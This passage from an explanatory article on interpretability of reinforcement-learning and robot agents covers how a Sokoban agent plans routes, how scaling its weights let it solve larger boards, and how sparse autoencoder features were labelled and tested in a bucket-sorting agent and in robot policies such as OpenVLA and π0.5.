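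In another edit, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, it chose the shorter. The network normally finds short routes because they are completed first, and it doesn't seem to compare lengths.

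### Longer routes on larger boards

The agent trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and on much larger ones its plans fade as they get longer. If each square passes 90% of its activity to the next, 35% is left after 10 squares and only 4% after 30. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 90% to 108%, so the signal would no longer fade. The network's activation functions limit how large the signal can grow.

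In this way, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the network's memory. The agent then solved a 40 by 40 version of a level that it had solved at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. It also solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, compared with 15 by 15 before. The original output layers accept only 10 by 10 boards, so a small probe chose the moves. For the 40 by 40 level, the paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4, but an appendix gives 1.2 and shows that 1.4 leaves the plan stuck in a loop.

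This is an unusually good test of the explanation, because both the reason for the agent's failure and the way to repair it came from that explanation. However, the change went beyond the kernels that extend routes. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well, so something else in the memory weights must also matter.

### Composition, and help from the grid

The Sokoban agent gives better evidence of compositionality than any of the pictures discussed so far. The parts of its routes are single moves, such as "push right from here", and the kernels combine them by connecting each push to the pushes that can follow it. The agent uses the same parts and kernels for different boxes and levels. When researchers changed a kernel or the activity at a wall, the route changed as expected from this rule for combining moves. The agent also produced routes across a 40 by 40 board, which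 a network that had memorised whole routes from 10 by 10 boards could not have done.

The box channels also fit the definition of abstraction, because pushing a box right from a given square means the same thing regardless of the surrounding walls or how many moves away the push is.

The architecture accounts for part of this. Convolution alone makes the network reuse its kernels at every square, and running the same layers repeatedly lets a route grow over several passes. A 3 by 3 kernel reaches one square in each direction, which is as far as a push moves a box. Each channel is the same size as the board, so the researchers could compare the two directly once they had corrected for shifts of a square or two.

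The agent still had to learn a great deal in training, because nothing in the architecture requires a channel to stand for one direction, a "right" kernel to point right, or walls to produce negative activity. But if an agent with mostly dense layers learned the same method, its plan would be much harder to find. It would also be much harder to find in a game like CoinRun, where the view scrolls and a position on the screen doesn't correspond to a fixed place in the level. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different architecture and in an agent for a small version of Pacman, but both games take place on grids.

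The method seems to recur across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks trained from different random starting points, using a program that labels channels by how well they predict future moves. They found 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels in each. All four networks had both short-term and long-term channels and similar kernels for extending routes, and most had clear inhibition between directions. However, the program's labels for box and agent channels in the original network only partly matched the manual ones, with an F1 score of 73.7% (100% would be perfect agreement).

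The researchers also don't know why the original agent sometimes works on one box, switches to another and then returns to the first. Moving the agent by one square can change which plan it chooses, for no apparent reason.

### Sparse autoencoders need the same tests

When superposition spreads features over many units, researchers label sparse autoencoder features instead of single channels, but these labels are also hypotheses.

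Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an agent that sorts nine objects into four buckets. In each attempt, one of two hidden rules assigns each shape to a bucket, and the only feedback is whether the game accepts a move. The agent, a small transformer, learned first from scripted moves and then from reward. It usually tries one rule and switches to the other if the game rejects the move.

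Tan and colleagues selected features for concepts such as "the agent chose a circle". Among other criteria, they required the concept to be true in at least 80% of the decisions in which the feature was active. When a concept was true, at least one of its selected features was active 78.5% of the time for shapes and 100% for buckets.

The perfect score for buckets is less impressive than it looks, because a group of features can be less precise than its members. Suppose two features are each active in 100 decisions. They share 80 correct decisions, but each has 20 false alarms of its own. Each feature is right 80% of the time. A group counts as active when any of its features is, so this pair is active in 120 decisions and right in only 80 of them, or 67%. The actual groups of bucket features were right 51.3% of the time on average.

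Some single features were easier to interpret. One was active when the agent began an attempt by putting a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeds about half the time, as expected from a guess between two rules. But the researchers had also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores, which favours features related to the chosen shape and bucket. They only compared features with recorded decisions and did not change any features during play, so these results show what information the features carry but not whether the agent uses it.

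The study of the key-collecting agent did include interventions. Its author could redirect the agent to several different objects by activating a single sparse autoencoder feature at different strengths, and the network's own channels had much the same effect. The author had expected the autoencoders to find a separate feature for each key and the gem. Most of the successful edits needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity, so they are weak evidence about ordinary play. The author considers the experiments that set activity to zero more reliable, because zero is within the normal range.

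The most thorough tests so far are on robots. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. These networks learned mainly by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, so they are not agents in the sense used here, but the same methods apply.

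Ahmed and colleagues named features by a fixed rule instead of by eye. They first listed concepts, such as "the gripper closes next" or "the bowl is grasped". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true nearly every time the feature was active, and kept the name only if its precision was at least 90% in new episodes. In the network OpenVLA, some names held even on a task that was not used to choose them. Single neurons, random directions and an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of the network produced no names that held.

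Earlier in 2026, Swann and colleagues classed fewer than one in 200 OpenVLA features as general and most of the rest as memorised from particular episodes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to method. The earlier study averaged activity over each whole frame before training its autoencoder, and a person named the features by inspecting episodes.

To test whether a network acts through a named feature, researchers held the feature at a high value while a simulated robot moved. In OpenVLA, this test confirmed 12 of 14 features for directions of movement. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, and random features had little effect.

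In the same test on another network, π0.5, activating the feature for movement along +x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. The feature was active when the arm was about to move along +x, so its label was accurate as a prediction but not as a guide to what activating it would do. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal for activation directions found with ordinary probes, and conclude that it comes from the way π0.5 encodes its decisions.

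These tests covered only features for upcoming movements. A feature for "the bowl is grasped" is closer to what people usually mean by an abstract concept, but the evidence for that label is still only correlational.
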